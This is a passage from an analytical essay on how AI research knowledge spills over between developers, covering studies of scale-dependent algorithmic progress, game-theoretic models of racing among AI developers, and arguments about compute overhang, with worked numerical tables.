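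In one case, the follower runs an equally good research programme that started four months later, learns nothing from the leader, and needs 12 months for each level. In the other, it copies every advance within four months of seeing it, but would need 24 months for each level on its own. The follower's progress differs between the two cases only if the leader stops after level 1.

| | Follower works independently | Follower copies |
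|---|---|---|
| Level 2 with the leader active | Month 16 | Month 16 |
| Level 3 with the leader active | Month 28 | Month 28 |
| Level 2 if the leader stops | Month 16 | Month 28 |
| Level 3 if the leader stops | Month 28 | Month 52 |
| How much sooner the leader's work brings level 3 to the field | 4 months | 28 months |

The leader reaches level 3 in month 24, so its work brings that level forward by 4 months in the first case and 28 months in the second. More data on release dates can't show which case is correct as long as both companies keep to the same schedule.

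Among models with published estimates, the open-weight ones use much less compute than their closed competitors. Kimi K2.5 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5 about 7 × 10²⁵, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Companies working entirely alone with a tenth of the compute would probably fall further and further behind. Open-weight developers haven't fallen much further behind, which suggests they are getting outside help. Some of it may come from distillation, but open-weight developers also publish methods that they can all use, and those would keep the lag short even if the leaders' knowledge never leaked.

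### What happens if innovations stay proprietary

If the leaders' knowledge does matter, keeping it secret should slow everyone else. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, provide a way to think about how much. They compare a frontier developer with one whose budget never grows. Each begins with effective compute C₀, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. After t years,

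$$C_{\text{frontier}} = C_0(g_i \, g_a \, g_h)^t \qquad C_{\text{fixed}} = C_0(g_a \, g_h)^t$$

where g_h is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, g_a the yearly improvement in methods and data, and g_i the yearly growth in the frontier developer's investment. The model assumes that both developers benefit equally from g_a. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the other developer's g_a is smaller.

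For example, a frontier model might need 100 times as much effective compute as a small developer can afford. If the developer's budget stays fixed and computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, the developer reaches the frontier model's level after ln 100 / ln(g_a g_h) years.

| Yearly gain from shared methods | Time to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times, as implied by Mertens and colleagues' main estimate | 2.9 years |
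| 1.5 times | 6.2 years |
| None | 13.7 years |

Spillovers from leading developers could therefore save a developer with little money years of catching up. Actual followers raise their budgets and release models after a few months, so the table shows only how sensitive catch-up is to shared progress. It also does not show who produces that progress. If most of it comes from universities and open-weight developers, the leaders' secrecy does little to slow followers.

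Fogelson and colleagues think proprietary innovations could slow catch-up substantially. But they find that the gap still closes in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, provided that some shared progress continues. Their theorem doesn't require shared progress, because cheaper chips alone would keep the follower's effective compute growing.

On a measure without an upper limit, the gap between leader and follower can last forever. Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong. A leader with an error rate of 2% per step can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time, while a follower with an error rate of 4% can manage about 17. If both halve their error rates, the gap in error rate shrinks from two percentage points to one, but the leader can now handle about 69 steps and the follower 34, so the gap in task length roughly doubles.

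The measure that matters depends on the danger. A model either can or can't guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, so secrecy only delays the day when many developers have that capability. If the danger comes from outpacing defenders who also have AI, the follower may never catch up. Fogelson and colleagues add that even a gap that eventually closes normally widens first. So if open-weight models fell a few more months behind, that would not show that the leaders' secrets had stopped spreading.

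## Controlled experiments on whether methods found at large scale help smaller developers

The model of catch-up by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues assumes that shared methods help a small developer as much as a frontier developer. Experiments that Fogelson published with Hans Gundlach and others at MIT suggest that this assumption is wrong for some of the most important methods. If a method works better with more compute, its discovery at OpenAI could help Google a great deal while helping a university very little.

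### Measuring what a method is worth

Ablations, which retrain a model with one component removed or replaced, can show how much compute that component saves. If a model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach a given loss (prediction error) with the component and 2 × 10¹⁶ without it, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. This measure comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which finds a small model with an improvement that beats a larger model without it, then divides the larger model's compute by the smaller one's.

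One number is enough if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a function f instead, defined so that

$$\text{loss}_{\text{new}}\big(C/f(C)\big) = \text{loss}_{\text{old}}(C)$$

where C is the compute that the old method uses. If f is flat, everyone gains by the same factor. If it rises with C, developers with more compute gain more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already drawn this distinction between "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" advances.

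### The missing gains

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted a statistical model to published language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The fit doesn't identify the methods responsible, so Gundlach and colleagues tested the obvious candidates on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

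| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller still. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each generation's components suit one another. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

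They also took estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't easily test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total comes to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, the best language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, the type OpenAI used for GPT-3. The best results at each level of compute followed two curves:

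$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The floor here is 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of it, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The gap widens because the LSTM's curve is flatter. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes the transformer

$$(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.093} \approx 27$$

times as much compute, and takes the LSTM

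$$(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067} \approx 98$$

times as much. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, which is how 7.9 becomes roughly 29. On the same curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

The newer transformer components and the optimiser showed almost no such growth. The only other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. They calculated its effect from published formulas instead of training models. Extending these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives the following breakdown.

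| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The reconstructed total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 figure.

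### How far the curves can stretch

The 352 comes from extending curves measured on tiny models by roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger than they measured. With the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, about twice the current figure. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every variation.

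Outside estimates give some support to the shorter extrapolation to 2017. Gundlach's team estimates that the transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at that year's compute levels. Ho's team had estimated 60-fold, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. No comparable check exists for 2023, since by then developers had little reason to train a huge LSTM. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs.

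Ho's own data seem to be evidence against scale dependence. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, his team let the scaling exponents change over time and found a negligible effect. But published models became newer and larger together, which makes it hard to tell a better method from one that merely benefits more from size. The controlled experiment is better evidence on that question, at least for small models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now thinks scale dependence and better data both played an important role, though he calls the extrapolation heroic and warns against relying too much on one paper.

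### The mistake that Chinchilla corrected

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is usually cited as a prime example of a useful spillover, but it also spread a mistake. It advised developers to train very large models on fairly little data. With ten times the compute, its rule called for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, and for the next two years developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

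At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check the rule. Most of them had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. They found that model size and data should grow equally, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as many tokens. They modelled the loss as

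$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor. The next term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data. DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Putting both models into the formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, shows what was wrong with Gopher.

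| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total above the floor | 0.30 | 0.25 |

By the same formula, a model with a better balance of size and training data could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

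The correction helps a developer more if it has more compute. These figures come from Gundlach and colleagues' formula and assume that the developer had followed Kaplan's rule exactly.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | about 18 |

Real developers were probably less wrong than the formula implies. Gopher's waste was fourfold, well below what the formula gives for its budget, and Gundlach and colleagues note that it's unclear which rule developers followed for many models.

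DeepMind published the result, so every developer could use it for free. But finding it did not require a frontier-scale run. In one of DeepMind's three methods, the largest training budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a percent of Gopher's. Training Chinchilla confirmed a prediction that DeepMind had already made from smaller runs.

Even those runs may have been larger than necessary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected it, using models with at most 901 million parameters and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. One H100 chip running at 40% of full speed could do the largest run in about 18 hours, although the study needed more than 900 runs. The study measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute. Kaplan's value was 0.88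 and Hoffmann's was about 0.5.

| Correction, each added to the ones above it | Value of a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.50–0.52 |

The missing last layer mattered because it accounts for most of the compute in a tiny model but only about a tenth in the larger ones. Small experiments misled OpenAI, but better-designed ones at the same scale would have given the right answer. Porian and colleagues already knew that answer, while in 2020 nobody knew that anything needed fixing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests the error survived until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge.

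DeepMind's larger experiments therefore probably led to the correction sooner, but other developers could have found it with a smaller budget. Developers also no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter very closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, and that many developers now train smaller models on far more data because smaller models are cheaper to run.

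### Which followers gain

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods gave perhaps a 20-fold improvement in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement from better hardware. When a leading developer discovers a method that mainly benefits large training runs, it does little to help a university catch up.

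The companies that follow the frontier most closely are large by this standard, though. DeepSeek-V3-Base used about 250 times as much training compute as the typical 2023 model in the reconstruction. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, an advance like the transformer is worth about 2.4 times less than to the leader. The benefit of Chinchilla scaling falls by about the same factor from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Such a company still gets most of the benefit on a logarithmic scale. Scale dependence therefore does little to reduce the externality among large companies. It mostly excludes developers who were already thousands of times behind and were never likely to push the frontier forward.

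The benefit of a scale-dependent discovery also keeps growing after publication, as developers use more compute. If a company adopted the transformer in 2018 and has since bought a thousand times more compute, its advantage over an LSTM has grown by a further factor of about 14, even if it has learned nothing new. But that doesn't help it overtake a rival that also uses transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, whose methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

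Small developers have gained more from better data than from better model recipes. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for which they combined public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the top budget, six years of improvements in data were worth a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for recipes. The recipe figure broadly agrees with Gundlach's finding that, apart from the transformer itself, changes in model design are worth little at small scale.

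Those two gains don't multiply either. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that independence evidently doesn't extend to compute.

The data gains matter for spillovers because these datasets were public, while frontier developers mostly keep their best data to themselves. A small developer can therefore improve a lot without learning anything from a leader's latest run. An informal example is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold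 saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. The essay was written by someone who reports having no experience of training language models, so the split is only plausible.

### Whether important discoveries need large experiments

If the most important methods show their value only at large scale, smaller developers could not find them on their own, and the leader whose experiments reveal them would be hard to replace. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering such methods, because nobody would notice a method that performs badly in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small developer can't tell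 which ideas will fail at large scale, so even a leader's list of failures would be valuable to it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. For innovations that did need substantial resources, the compute required has doubled every year.

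Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by importance, and by Gundlach's measure most innovations hardly matter, so the missing half could include the important ones. But the transformer, by far the most valuable change in Gundlach's reconstruction, was already 7.9 times better than an LSTM in experiments that a university can afford. Its advantage grew with scale, but was large enough to notice in these smaller experiments.

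Large rivals would also find a scale-dependent method more easily as their own compute grew. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM a hundredfold, so someone would soon notice. This makes secrecy less effective against other large companies.

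The growth of compute gives a rough idea of how long a leader's advantage could last. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a discovery becomes visible only at ten times a rival's current compute, and the rival grows at that rate, it reaches the necessary scale after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.1} \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

A leader that published at once could therefore speed up that rival by about 19 months, or longer if the rival would still have needed time to find the idea. If a discovery's benefits are already visible at the rival's present scale, as the transformer's were in 2017, the rival already has enough compute to find it, and the time saved depends on how soon the rival would have thought of it.

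### Newer methods and reinforcement learning

Gundlach's experiments cover pre-training methods up to 2023. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot models that the paper doesn't test, and one of the paper's authors replied that these techniques fell outside the period the paper was meant to explain. Mixture-of-experts models may be a more serious omission. Gundlach's team gives them a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ a lot, but if either is right, scale-dependent methods matter even more than the 88% figure suggests.

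A compute-equivalent gain also misses methods that make large runs possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that such methods were the main contribution of model research after 2019. Techniques that keep a huge run stable, or that fit a longer text into memory, may save no FLOP on a small model, and only developers with very large runs have much use for them.

Reinforcement learning may depend even more on scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve. If the model starts near zero, the curve is approximately

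$$R(C) = \frac{A}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where A is the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model gets halfway there, and B the steepness. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway after 1 unit of compute, while another has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway after 3. With B at 1, the method with the lower ceiling leads by 25% to 17.5% after 1 unit and trails by 48% to 64% after 30. A small developer that stopped early would choose the wrong one.

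The paper found real cases of such reversals, and it warns that reliance on large experiments sidelines most academics. Its results could ease the problem, because curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted final performance. If other methods are equally predictable, developers could compare them using a fraction of the compute that full runs need, and published curves would help smaller laboratories the most.

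Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute the way Gundlach did for pre-training. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows, because weak models have too few successes to reward, and DeepSeek's early failures with small models are consistent with this. But the benefits of a method that works best at large scale can still reach small developers through distillation, as they did with the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

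## Formal models of racing and compute overhang

The experiments on training methods show what one developer can gain from another's discoveries, but they leave out rivalry, which economists study with game theory. They specify what each developer can choose and what it stands to gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would benefit by changing only its own. These models show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they are not evidence of how companies behave.

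Race models are used to study how fast developers go. The debate about compute overhang is about whether progress later slows enough to offset part of the speedup from a large training run.

### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

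A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

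| Enmity e | Weight of capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know any capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the gap between its capability and the runner-up's. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by at least that gap. The added risk isn't worth it to the runner-up as long as the leader's safety is no higher than the gap divided by e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a gap of 1 or more, it can take every precaution without being overtaken.

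In the last row, where enmity and μ are both low, the race is safer when every team knows every other team's capability than when each knows only its own, so more knowledge does not always mean more danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), which models states instead of companies, also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

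A company that announces impressive test scores while hiding its methods gives its rivals this kind of knowledge. But we can't use the model to estimate how many months are lost because of the announcement, since it doesn't include the passage of time. Each team chooses once and can't react to what the others do.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

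If racing carries little risk, the two firms can't sustain a slow pace, because either would gain by speeding up. If the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and going slowly are both stable, so the firms can still get stuck in a race even when both would prefer to go slowly.

It helps here if rivals can see each other. Suppose one firm breaks away from a joint slow pace. If g is half the maximum speed, the disaster rate is constant and above the threshold, and the other values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the formulas give these payoffs.

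| What the firm does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the slow pace | 0.400 |
| Races, and the rival responds at once | 0.345 |
| Races, and the rival never finds out | 0.417 |

Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden long enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that a long gap between building a model internally and releasing it makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the risk is so high that firms would hold back anyway. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could close the gap.

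Armstrong's teams can use what they know about each other only to decide how many corners to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use that knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. The expectation of punishment keeps both firms slow. Their other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), adds that transparency is not enough without trust. When each firm is nearly certain that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of their remaining doubt about each other.

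Both results concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, not of how it achieved that capability. In practice the two are hard to separate, because announcing a capability also shows that it is possible. A company that reveals its progress to reassure competitors may also help them, and neither model includes that effect.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three developers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share x of its compute, which it chooses, to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months regardless of what the developers choose.

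Developer n's payoff is

$$U_n = e^{-H}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi\, p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the total danger accumulated by all three developers. The second reduces the value of a late arrival, where T is the arrival date and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In the last factor, Π is a commercial prize that only one developer wins, p is the chance of winning it, and B is what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

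In Gan's set-up, more capable models and faster progress both increase danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Going slowly therefore means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spending longer at each level.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
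| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed a research share of 50%, and adjusted the importance of a head start until three competing developers would choose that share. The 69 months results from choosing the common share that maximises the developers' total payoff. This calculation leaves out losses and benefits to everyone else, so it does not give the best pace for society.

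The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a racing developer requires a larger reduction in danger to justify waiting. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the discount rate. A racing developer requires about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 offset the discount rate, 0.5 arise because two-thirds of the danger it adds falls on its rivals, and 7.5 reflect the prize it might lose by waiting.

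The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, Gan's common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, which means a takeoff period of about 48 months by the same arrival formula. If the chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the shared danger alone push developers past a 50% share.

In Gan's main set-up, each developer has its own compute, and the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. Under these assumptions, adding a competitor speeds up the race. If each new developer adds danger of its own, a new competitor doesn't necessarily lead the others to devote more compute to research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more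 firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms in their model race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan's model allows a rough calculation of counterfactual acceleration through rivalry alone, since its three developers learn nothing from each other. With x in per cent and T in months, the arrival date follows from

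$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{50/x}\;\big(2^{18/12} - 1\big)$$

Gan reports how the other two developers respond when one holds back. The third column below applies the formula to their response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Rivals arrive after | Catastrophe if one holds back | Catastrophe if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
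| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |

If one of the three developers almost stops, the field reaches the end of the takeoff period about two months later than it otherwise would. The other two slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they still compete with each other.

The fall in risk from 75% to 57% is larger than a two-month delay would suggest. Most of it comes from the assumption that each developer's research carries a third of the total danger. Even if the rivals didn't slow down at all, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61%, because one source of danger would be nearly gone. If the danger instead comes from whichever developer is first, we should expect one company's restraint to reduce the risk much less.

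Rivals also might not slow down when one developer does. With three developers, the other two would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize were worth less than three times what each developer keeps regardless of the outcome. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so his model gives no firm reason to expect competitors to follow a small slowdown.

In the model, better safety research can also speed up the race. If each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% at the old pace. But the lower risk makes racing more attractive, so developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance of catastrophe back up to 66%. By the arrival formula, they finish about a month sooner. Safety research can therefore have a capabilities externality even when it adds nothing to capabilities,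 although safety still improves overall.

### How full sharing could slow a race

Gan's most surprising result is that complete knowledge spillover could slow the field down. If every developer publishes every capability finding at once, they all slow to the pace of the common rule.

Suppose a developer does some extra research. If it doesn't share the results, it alone arrives sooner, which improves its chance of winning the prize, while others bear two-thirds of the added danger. If it does share them, all three developers arrive sooner, so it gains no advantage over the others, and its share of the added danger matches its share of the benefit from earlier arrival. Its incentives then match the industry's, and at a 75% chance of catastrophe the industry would rather wait.

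Several assumptions carry this argument:

- **Publication is complete and immediate.** Even short delays leave much of the prize in play. A leader three to seven months ahead of two level rivals, roughly the lag of open-weight models, would win with a probability of 39% to 46% in Gan's contest, against 33% with no lead.
- **Nobody does private research on the side,** and no foreign rival uses the findings without publishing its own.
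- **Winning depends only on arrival dates.** In reality, a company with more chips or customers could profit more than others from the same findings.
- **Developers fear the catastrophe.** A company that thinks the risk negligible has no reason to slow down just because its findings are public.

Gan also leaves out the direct effect that makes spillovers worrying, which is that they speed up progress. He averages the developers' contributions, so three developers that share everything and keep their research shares at 50% progress no faster than one working alone. If their contributions added up instead, the arrival formula would give about 12.5 months rather than 18. Developers would still have an incentive to slow down in the ideal case, because they could cut their research to compensate. But if sharing were partial and some of the contest remained, progress might speed up without developers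 cutting their research.

Current practice is far from the ideal because leaders hide their methods and stay ahead for months. Gan's result is therefore no reason to think today's spillovers slow the race, but it weakens the claim that secrecy is always safer.

### Christiano's argument about overhang

In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano gave a four-step argument against the assumption that AGI arrives a year sooner if a training run brings a capability forward by a year.

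1. Progress depends partly on things that take calendar time, such as cheaper compute, rising investment, training new researchers and building products.
2. Better AI today speeds these up, but by less than a year for each year by which AI itself jumps ahead.
3. The field therefore uses up easy gains early and progresses more slowly afterwards. Christiano found it plausible that a one-year jump now would bring the end date forward by only half a year.
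4. Time near the end is worth more than time now, because more people work on safety as the danger becomes obvious, and they can study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

In his example, the world loses one year now and regains half a year later. If later years are worth twice as much, the two cancel out. More generally, if ρ is the fraction of a year regained and v the value of a later year relative to a present one, the net effect in present years is

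$$\rho v - 1$$

| Fraction regained (ρ) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. By the last column, acceleration would look very good even if only a quarter of the time were regained. But he thought the ratio for the average work was lower. v also has to cover everything else people do with the time, including passing laws, and it applies only if the regained months come near the end. Christiano claimed only that the overhang argument "claws back a lot of the apparent costs" of progress.

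He thought acceleration had gone from net good to net bad around GPT-3. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, with more time to respond to the risks. A ten-year jump would have shrunk to five years, the same ratio as in his main example. He was unsure of the date, and considered it fairly likely that he would later judge even the progress of 2023 beneficial, if good safety work turned out to need more capable systems to study.

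### When lost time comes back

If capability grows exponentially at a fixed rate, the time saved by a one-time jump is never lost later, as one participant in a related debate pointed out. For example, if capability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 10%, the field saves the roughly 50 days it would have needed for that gain. Every later milestone also arrives about 50 days sooner, while the absolute gain in capability from the discovery keeps growing.

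In the exponential model, the time saved stays at 50 days, because the extra investment grows at the same rate as everything else. This answers an argument by Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, that small accelerations compound, as an extra $2 billion of investment does at 20% a year.

The exponential is one case of a wider rule. Let capability C grow as

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = f(C)\,g(t)$$

where f is the effect of current capability on further progress and g stands for inputs that grow with the calendar, such as cheaper chips. If g is constant, a jump saves the same amount of time at every later milestone, whatever the shape of f. If g grows, part of the time comes back, because the field reaches the later stages while it still has fewer inputs. Suppose a sudden advance takes the field to where it would have been in a year. The table shows how much sooner the end date arrives.

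| Years left before the jump | g constant | g doubles every three years | g doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 1.4 months | under a day |
| 5 | 12 months | 4.4 months | 0.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9.3 months | 5.0 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

This simplified calculation is not Christiano's. His half-year corresponds to a jump about two to four years before the end, depending on how fast g grows. The table also shows one reason for the switch from good to bad. If g doubles every three years, then for the world to break even, later time must be worth 1.1 times as much as present time with ten years left, and 4.4 times as much with two years left.

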